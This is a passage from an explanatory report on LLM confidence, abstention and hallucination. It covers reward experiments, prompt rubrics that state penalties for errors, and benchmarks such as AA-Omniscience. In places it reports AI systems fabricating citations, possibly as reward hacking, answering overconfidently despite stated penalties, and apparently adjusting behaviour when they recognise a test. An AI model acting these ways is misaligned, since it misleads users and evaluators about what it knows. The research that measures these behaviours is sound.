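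The Brier version, however, gives a model no reason to abstain. An answer that is unlikely to be correct still scores slightly above zero on average if the model states its confidence accurately, while "I don't know" would count as incorrect and score at most zero. The ideal model under this reward answers every question and gives the probability that each answer is correct.

The team trained copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the team had removed one or both of those paragraphs for two thirds of the questions.

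| Training reward | Correct on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Correct on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Binary | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Binary plus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On HotpotQA, the calibration error of the copy trained with the binary reward fell from 53 to 37 points because the model got more questions right, and its confidence probably didn't fall. It was right 63% of the time, so it would have had the same 37-point error if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Its reported confidence was also no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the binary reward made calibration worse.

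The prompt for the Brier copy also told the model to analyse its own uncertainty, which alone could have produced the improvement. So Damani and colleagues gave the binary copy the same instructions, and its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. Without the analysis, the Brier copy's error rose from 3 to 9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. However, the binary copy had no training on percentages, so the experiment compares rewarding calibration with ignoring it, not with rewarding high percentages.

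The results on mathematics were similar. The Brier copy got 72.7% of answers correct with a calibration error of 10 points, while the binary copy got 72.9% correct with an error of 26 points. A variant first trained to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on unrelated datasets dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. The team suspects that the imitation stage caused the model to lose earlier knowledge.

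Reporting confidence as a percentage can serve the same purpose as abstaining if a developer hides every answer whose reported confidence is below a threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics. The approaches performed equally well when wrong answers carried no penalty, but the models trained to abstain scored higher when wrong answers lost points.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

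Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their confidence can be informative at one point in the reasoning and useless at another. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares three kinds of post-training at several points in the reasoning: imitation of worked solutions, reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome, and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model gives feedback on the trained model's own attempts.

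For the model trained with reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning only weakly predicted whether it would solve the problem. Its confidence at the end of reasoning was better for identifying reliable solutions than the other two models' confidence was. The distilled model's more confident solutions were less reliable, so keeping only those made the combined answer worse. A single calibration figure for the final answer would not show these differences.

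In at least some cases, binary training makes a model's written confidence uninformative without erasing the information behind it. The percentages that Damani's binary copy wrote were uninformative, but its internal probabilities were sometimes more useful. On HotpotQA, it gave the correct answer a higher internal probability in 72% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, but on mathematics it did so in only 52%.

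*CALIBER* (2026) trains models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to estimate their confidence both before and after reasoning. The early estimate would be useful for deciding whether a question is worth the effort. Applying all the rewards from the start caused difficulty, because the rewards for the later estimate and for the answer varied much more between attempts than the reward for the early estimate. *CALIBER* therefore trains the early estimate first and adds the other rewards in a second stage.

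### Training the model or filtering its answers

If the model contains usable information about its errors, a developer could have a separate component decide which answers to show instead of training the model further. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches with Qwen3-14B on short factual questions.

Their score gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where *t* is the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. This is the same error-penalty rule on a different scale.

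For the first approach, the researchers ran reinforcement learning twelve times on 504 questions from the TriviaQA dataset, using four versions of the training with three random starting points each. For the second, the original model answered each question and then judged whether its answer was true. The researchers adjusted the resulting probability using 500 other questions, and a simple filter showed the answer only if the adjusted probability was above the threshold. They also trained a "selector", a small add-on that learned from 8,000 labelled examples of the model's own output to recognize correct answers.

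The table averages the results over thresholds of 65% and 85%. NQ-Open is a second set of questions not used in training. "Score" is points per 100 questions, and always abstaining would score 0.

| System | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong when answering | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong when answering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
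| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |

In all three training runs, the selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the simple filter and was wrong less often. The three selectors took under two hours to train in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

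Terven and colleagues call their reinforcement learning results inconclusive because the differences between the four versions changed direction from one starting point to another. But the training clearly increased abstention, since all four versions answered far fewer questions than the original model. In earlier runs, the team compared a binary reward with one that penalized errors, using three models on both datasets. The reward with the penalty gave better results in all six tests, by 13 to 45 points per 100 questions, but it beat always abstaining in only one.

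A model can't learn when to abstain unless it sometimes abstains during training. If it answers a question in all eight attempts, comparing them teaches it only to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. The models in *TruthRL* already abstained about 15% of the time, so their attempts at a question often included both answers and abstentions to compare.

None of the systems in the table beat always abstaining on NQ-Open. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the confidence estimates on TriviaQA, and those estimates were too high for the new questions. Grading also lowered the scores, because it counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed answer. One of the researchers reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. After these corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was still slightly negative,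 but too close to zero to show whether answering was worse than abstaining. Strict matching can also distort training, because it penalizes correct answers in unexpected wording and so encourages unnecessary abstention.

### Fake citations: ignorance or incentive?

A model might invent a reference because it doesn't know a real one, or because training has rewarded answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

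The study used 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited ones, and the rest had no correct citation. A model is unlikely to have memorized the citation for an obscure work, and for the last group there is none to memorize. Naboulsi reasoned that if ignorance alone caused fabrication, the model should behave similarly on these two groups, but that if post-training had created an incentive to fabricate, fabrication should increase most for the obscure works.

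Naboulsi tested three model families with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and after three successive stages of post-training. For questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. But fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works, so the predicted difference between the two did not appear. With only twelve models, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised this chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

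This null result doesn't rule out an incentive, because training that rewards citations in general could make a model cite freely on every question, obscure or not. The timing is harder to explain by rewards alone, since most of the increase in fabrication came before training used any reward. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base level after imitation training, and 17 times after both preference training and the final stage.

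The rate is also low for base models partly because they cite less often, which gives them fewer chances to fabricate a citation. One of them cited something in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its fully trained version.

The clearest effect came from changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate of the post-trained models from 34% to 74%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. An incentive learned in training could explain this, but so could instruction-following, because a model that can't produce real citations can only comply by inventing them.

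Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they were in a standard format. It rated the fully trained model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both had the same number of citations. A reward that counts references without checking them would therefore favour models that fabricate more. The experiment doesn't show whether any developer's reward does this.

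The absolute rates are uncertain. The automated judge detected about 78% of the fabricated citations in a hand-labelled sample, and about 78% of the citations it flagged were actually fabricated. Naboulsi did all the labelling alone. The differences between conditions are large enough that such errors would not erase them, but the study's conclusion on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Proof would require changing the reward for citations during training, as Wei and colleagues did for short factual answers.

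### Small models and frontier training

Apart from *CALIBER*, all the experiments above that changed a reward used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and their training was brief by commercial standards. They are still good evidence about the direction of the effect, because the comparison between an abstention and the group average works the same way at any model size, and separate teams found that penalizing errors increased abstention in Qwen, Llama and SmolLM2 models.

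The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to commercial assistants. In these experiments, the last stage of training used one reward on one kind of question. Companies train commercial assistants on many kinds of task with many rewards, some of which may favour honesty. That may be why GPT-5-mini still declines most SimpleQA questions.

Larger models may also respond differently from small ones. They answer more questions correctly, so fewer of their training groups would consist entirely of wrong answers, which is where abstaining is most advantageous. They may also be better at exploiting a flawed reward, which is why Damani and colleagues worry about deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Terven and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the models also differed in their earlier training, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

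Another limitation is that the experiments tracked abstentions, percentages and invented references, but not hedges such as "probably" or an assertive tone. Testing the effect on tone would require a reward that depends on an answer's wording, and graders who can tell whether its degree of caution was justified.

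## Prompt experiments: whether models follow a stated penalty for errors

Training with a penalty for errors makes a model abstain more. Stating the penalty in the question is easier because it requires no further training. Experiments with already trained models show that instructions can change abstention rates by tens of percentage points. But the size of the penalty has much less effect than it should, and even leading models answer too often when the penalty is high.

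### Open and closed rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. SimpleQA is normally closed rubric. Its grader sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, an ideal model gets as many questions right as possible without attempting those it isn't confident about. The questions include none of this information, so whether a guess will help or hurt the model's score can't be inferred from them.

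An open rubric adds a line or two to each question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the wording Kalai and colleagues used. For a confidence threshold of 75%, the prompt begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for an error. When errors carry no penalty, the instruction is "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure."

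Open rubrics also let researchers test whether one model's behavior changes across several penalties. With a closed rubric, the prompt is the same whatever the penalty, so changing the penalty can change only the scoring.

### Four leading models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to see whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination:

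1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If they don't, it abstains.

They tested this check with a closed rubric and with open rubrics for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. For the open rubric with no penalty, which tells the model never to abstain, they changed the last two steps so that the model picked the better of its two answers. The table shows the average score per question without the check, then with it.

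| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, penalty of 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

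The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini, the check reduced wrong answers from 28 to 9 per 100 questions and correct answers from 71 to 61. Many users would welcome that trade, but an accuracy leaderboard would show only the 10-point loss.

Subtracting a point for each error makes the check worthwhile, even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also helps the models make better choices without any check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22.

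The results under the open rubric with no penalty support the method less strongly. The gains are only 0.01 or 0.02, and they come from choosing between two attempts, not from abstaining. The check also needs three model calls per question instead of one, and the team did not adjust for the extra calls.

### Why a negative score indicates overconfidence

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The table below shows the scores, as quoted by Moon. Its last two columns are calculated from the published scores, and the last column assumes that a model gives no more correct answers at a penalty of 9 than when told to guess.

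| Model | Score at a penalty of 3 | Score at a penalty of 9 | Wrong answers per 100, closed rubric | Wrong answers per 100, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 28 | At most 25 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 44 | At most 20 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 47 | At most 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 30 | At most 16 |

At a penalty of 9, one wrong answer cancels nine correct ones. A model that answered only when it had a better than 90% chance of being right would have a positive expected score. Claude's score of −1.01 means that at most about 80% of its answers were right, and the other three models did worse. All four answered questions they were instructed to skip.

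Gemini had the highest score at penalties of 0, 1 and 3 but the lowest at 9, so knowing more facts evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement about when to answer.

Kalai and colleagues call these results strong overconfidence. The term describes the models' behavior but doesn't identify the cause. A model could overestimate its chance of being right, or it could estimate that chance well but fail to compare it with the threshold.

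### A cautious model told to guess

The same team also compared two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on the same questions.

| Model | Rubric | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Open, no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Open, no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

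With the closed rubric, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers. Telling both models to guess puts GPT-5-mini ahead, so its lower accuracy came from caution rather than from knowing less.

The results also suggest that GPT-5-mini chose well when to abstain, answering questions it had a fair chance of getting right and declining those it would almost certainly have got wrong. Under the closed rubric, about 43% of its answers were right. The instruction to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 more correct ones. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right.

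### Eleven models and penalties of up to 100

Mohamadi and colleagues found that models barely responded to stated penalties. Before the training experiments described earlier, they tested 11 finished models on GSM8K, GPQA and medical exam questions from MedQA. The prompt allowed abstention, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked the model to maximize its expected score. A control version had no penalty.

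The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The share of wrong answers on GSM8K barely changed when the penalty rose from 1 to 100. Models built for long reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were no better, and some models became less accurate at higher penalties.

Answering every question is sometimes the right choice. A model that is right 90% of the time and can't tell which answers are wrong would average 0.8 points per question by answering everything at a penalty of 1, and 0.4 at a penalty of 5. It would average −1.6 at 25 and −9.1 at 100, so the clearest failures are at the two highest penalties.

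With a penalty of 100, scores are also very sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If 1% of the reference answers were wrong, even a model that solved every problem would score slightly below zero. Mistakes at that rate can't explain error rates above 10%, but they make the exact scores at this penalty hard to interpret.

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. They conclude that the prompt's format is not the only problem, because the models can follow it and sometimes discuss their uncertainty.

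### When one line matters more than the threshold

Moon's results make it harder to dismiss format as a factor. The study tested four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of post-training, for 12 versions in all. The 1,000 short questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects. With a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored below zero.

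Moon then added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt for 500 of the questions. At the same threshold, the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold had almost no effect. The table shows how often the models abstained.

| Model | Rule alone, 50% threshold | Rule alone, 90% threshold | With added line, 50% threshold | With added line, 90% threshold |
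|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't become much more cautious. Phi-4 had plenty of room to abstain more, yet its abstention rate changed by only about 3 percentage points. Without the added line, the 12 versions on average abstained slightly less at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more.

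The added line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt stated no scoring rule. Other wording changes also had large effects. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, without stating a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

Moon also compared each model's choices on the same question across five thresholds. If a model follows the rule and its confidence in its answer stays the same, it should never abstain at one threshold and then answer at a higher one. The 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released OLMo 3 on 40.1%.

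The open model OLMo 2 32B did not fail. In Moon's separate test, it averaged +0.33 points per question at the 75% threshold without the added line.

### More caution, but not enough

A model can become more cautious as the penalty rises and still answer too often. Suppose a model overestimates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points and answers only when its estimate is above the stated threshold. At a 50% threshold, it answers when its real chance is above 35%, and at a 90% threshold, when it is above 75%. It abstains more at the higher threshold, but it still answers some questions with only a 76% chance of being right, which can make its score negative. The results from Kalai and colleagues fit this pattern.

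Models can also abstain too often. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Large models in that work abstained more as the threshold rose, but their actual cutoffs did not match the ones in the instruction.

This doesn't explain why the other two studies found so little change, which is probably partly due to differences between models. Moon gave the four released small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a related benchmark, using the wording from Kalai and colleagues. None abstained detectably more at the 90% threshold than at the 75% threshold. At 75%, OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of the questions and got the other 24 wrong.

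The type of question may also matter. Models usually lack the facts needed to answer SimpleQA's obscure questions. On GSM8K, they can work through a problem and reach a plausible result even after making a mistake, so they may have little indication that the answer is wrong.

The prompts also differed. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold and offered credit for abstaining, while Mohamadi and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. Moon cites a study, I-CALM, in which the reward for abstaining affected models' choices far more than the penalty for errors did. But Kalai and colleagues found similar performance when they tried error penalties on a small scale. Moon's models abstained 24% of the time instead of 20% when given a version with point penalties. None of these studies gave the same models both sets of questions with both wordings, so it is unknown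 how much each difference contributed.

### Poor self-knowledge, poor decisions or the wrong format

To follow a stated threshold, a model must treat abstaining as an acceptable reply, estimate its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. The effect of the added line suggests the small models often fail at the first step. Moon designed further tests for the other two steps.

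Moon tested whether models could compare a probability with the threshold when they didn't have to estimate the probability themselves. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed a model its own earlier answer, gave it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked it to either give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04.

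When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and the three Tulu 3 versions scored between 0.30 and 0.51. These models could partly compare two numbers but barely did so when they saw their own answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so their low scores don't come only from failing to apply the rule. The scale is also strict, because a model whose choices shift very gradually around the right threshold can score as low as 0.05.

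The models also had some ability to recognize their own errors. In a new chat, Moon asked each model whether its earlier answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" separated correct answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.66 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. But their written confidence was far too high in most cases. The released Tulu 3 gave at least 90% confidence for 99% of its answers, although none of the 12 versions got more than 61% right when told to answer every question.

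Moon then adjusted the true-or-false probabilities against known answers and used them in an external filter like the one Terven and colleagues built. At a threshold of 50%, the filter let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75%, it let through 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 90%, it let through 4%, of which 89% were right. At the 50% threshold, the filter clearly outscored the models' own choices about when to answer with the added line in the prompt.

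This suggests that the models don't fully use their self-knowledge when deciding whether to answer, but also that this self-knowledge is limited. At the 75% threshold, the filter did only slightly better than always abstaining and was not clearly better than the models' own choices. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied the filter to PopQA, the filter let through answers to 29% of the questions at that threshold and scored worse than always abstaining.

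The evidence about the cause is less direct for leading models. The two-answer check improved the scores of all four at every penalty, so whether a model's two answers agreed was useful information that a single reply didn't fully reflect. But some of that information comes from sampling a second answer, so the result doesn't prove that the model could have made the better choice the first time.

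### Exam-like wording and style

Instructions can also change a model's style. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. On arithmetic and date problems, the exam-like prompts made its reasoning about 300 to 360 characters longer. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at the medium reasoning setting and 12 at the high setting, with 50 runs for each combination.

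Ahmed and colleagues interpret the longer reasoning as a sign that the model recognizes a test and changes its presentation. A simpler explanation is that it followed instructions, since the exam-like prompts asked for step-by-step work and the everyday ones for just the answer. The same problem affects a comparison in which one prompt both said that someone would review the reasoning and asked the model to show its steps.

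A test of praise is more relevant to confidence. One prompt rewarded the model for hedging when uncertain, and the other rewarded confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 3 or 4 of 24 replies with the cautious prompt and in 1 of 24 with the confident one. It gave 4 confident wrong answers with the cautious prompt and 8 with the confident one. Accuracy was the same with both prompts at the medium setting, but at the high setting the model got 19 of 24 right with the cautious prompt and 16 with the confident one.

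These numbers are too small to establish the size of any effect, and the models were directly instructed to behave as they did. Still, the results show that a few words of instruction can change tone while accuracy stays the same.

Permission to express uncertainty had a larger effect on requests for citations. When the prompt required exactly three article identifiers, the model supplied three in 35% of replies at the medium setting and 25% at the high setting. When the prompt allowed it to admit uncertainty instead, it did so in about three quarters of replies and gave no identifiers. Under lenient grading, every reply to the second prompt received full marks, so the perfect score mostly measured willingness to abstain rather than the ability to cite.

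### What a prompt can reveal about training

If a prompt changes a model's behavior, the old behavior was a default, not a fixed limit. One instruction almost eliminated GPT-5-mini's usual caution, so training had not made it unable to guess. When a prompt fails, the cause is less clear. It could be a habit from training, poor estimates of the model's own accuracy, difficulty applying the threshold, or a badly worded prompt.

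The failures that Mohamadi and colleagues found are therefore consistent with their claim that training taught the models to answer, but don't prove it, because the prompt test didn't compare copies of a model that differed only in the reward. Their later experiments made that comparison, so they are much better evidence that rewards can create the habit of answering.

Moon's comparison of training stages gives the claim only mixed support. Preference training raised the models' overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points on average but barely changed their accuracy. Yet all four model families scored better under the stated 75% rule after that stage. For OLMo 3, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, the last stage used verifiable rewards, and abstention under the rule changed by at most about 2 points. These comparisons can't isolate the reward's effect, but they show no sign that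 this stage made the models less likely to abstain.

Training can also produce caution that depends on a particular prompt. Moon trained the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 questions to follow the rule at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold not used in training, the model answered only about 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised the share answered to more than 90%.

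A version trained at four thresholds followed the stated threshold more closely, answering 64% of questions when it was 30%, 27% when it was 50% and 5% when it was 75%. With the same request for a short reply, it again answered 93%. A benchmark that always used the same instruction could make such a model look cautious, even though the caution disappears when a user asks it to be brief.

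## Released models: guessing, abstaining and the scores that reward each

In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA. The figures come from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on how it tested that model before release. The last two columns show points per 100 questions, calculated from these figures with the earlier scoring formula.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
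|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

The older o4-mini is 2 points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but 47 points behind when each error loses a point. The newer model leads whenever the penalty per error, *L*, is above about 0.04. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than the newer model but got only 2 more right. At a penalty of 1, both score below zero, which is worse than always abstaining.

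OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on this test, so a developer will sometimes accept a small loss of accuracy when errors also fall sharply. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, admitting uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. The comparison doesn't show which part of training made the newer model more cautious. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, so caution probably explains its lower accuracy on this test too.

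### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), makes the same case as OpenAI against grading without such a penalty, but makes an exception for work such as coding.

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The tested models have to answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools.

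A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. The main score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. This is the error-penalty rule with *L* = 1, so the confidence threshold is 50%. An automated grader labels each reply correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. A confident tone alone earns no points, though it may win votes on a preference leaderboard.

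The benchmark's second measure, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers. With OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, it gives 26/(26 + 52), or 33%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75/(75 + 1), or 99%, for o4-mini. OpenAI divides by all the questions, so it reports hallucination rates of 26% and 75% for the same answers.

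The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 99 right, its rate is 100%, because its one miss was a wrong answer, not an abstention. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it presumably declined most of the questions.

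### A year of results

The table shows the leader on each measure at four dates.

| Date | Highest main score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high), 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% or 28% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh), 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (high), 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
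| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

(The launch announcement gives both figures for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Words such as "high" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons before answering.)

At the launch of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the most accurate model did not have the highest main score. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 81% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Its wrong answers covered about 49% of all questions, and it scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only about 36% of the questions correctly but led the ranking because it abstained much more often. Only three models scored above zero.

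The last row uses a new version of the question set, which appeared in October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower on the new version because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

If partial answers count as 0, any two of the three measures are enough to estimate how a model's replies were divided. The estimates below are rounded, so some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

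| Model | Date | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

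GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy and rarely abstained. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* called GPT-5.5's tendency to guess a step backward. GPT-5.5 did abstain less than GPT-5, but it also answered fewer questions wrongly, about 37% instead of 49%, because it answered more of them correctly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, still rose from 81% to 86% because it abstained on a smaller share of those questions.

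The choice between the two November leaders depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable scores higher if the penalty is less than about half a point. At the benchmark's penalty of 1, Carbon scores 8 points higher.

### A natural experiment in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a single score, the Intelligence Index. In January 2026, version 4.0 added AA-Omniscience and two other tests and dropped three older ones, including MMLU-Pro. This removed a reward for guessing, since MMLU-Pro uses binary grading on ten-option questions, and added a penalty for it through AA-Omniscience. The Decoder reported scores of 50, 49 and 48 for the top three models on the new version, close enough for small changes to matter.

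Artificial Analysis kept AA-Omniscience at 15% of the index when version 5.0 dropped or replaced many of the other components in October 2026, and the weight was the same in version 5.0.1 in November. Accuracy accounts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate accounts for the other 5%.

Accuracy has twice the weight of the hallucination rate, but guessing can still lower the total. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong and abstains on the other 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%, so the test adds 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 points to its index. If it guesses on those 25 and gets 5 right, its accuracy rises to 55%, but its hallucination rate rises to 100%, and the test adds only 5.5 points. The index also includes HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives no credit for abstaining. An equal gain in accuracy on that test would add 0.5 points, so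 the model would still lose 1.5 points across the two tests.

More caution could have changed the order near the top of the index. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 55, one point below Claude Opus 4.8. The hallucination component then had a weight of 4%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) puts their hallucination rates that month at 86% and 36%, respectively. If GPT-5.5 had lowered its rate to 36% without losing any correct answers, it would have gained 2 points and moved ahead.

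If developers responded to this incentive, their models should have started to abstain more after January 2026. The table compares hallucination rates for successive models from four developers.

| Developer | November 2025 | April 2026 | September or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high), 81% | GPT-5.5 (xhigh), 86% | GPT-6 Astra (high), at most about 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus, 48% | Claude Opus 4.7, 36% | Claude Fable 5.1, about 69% |
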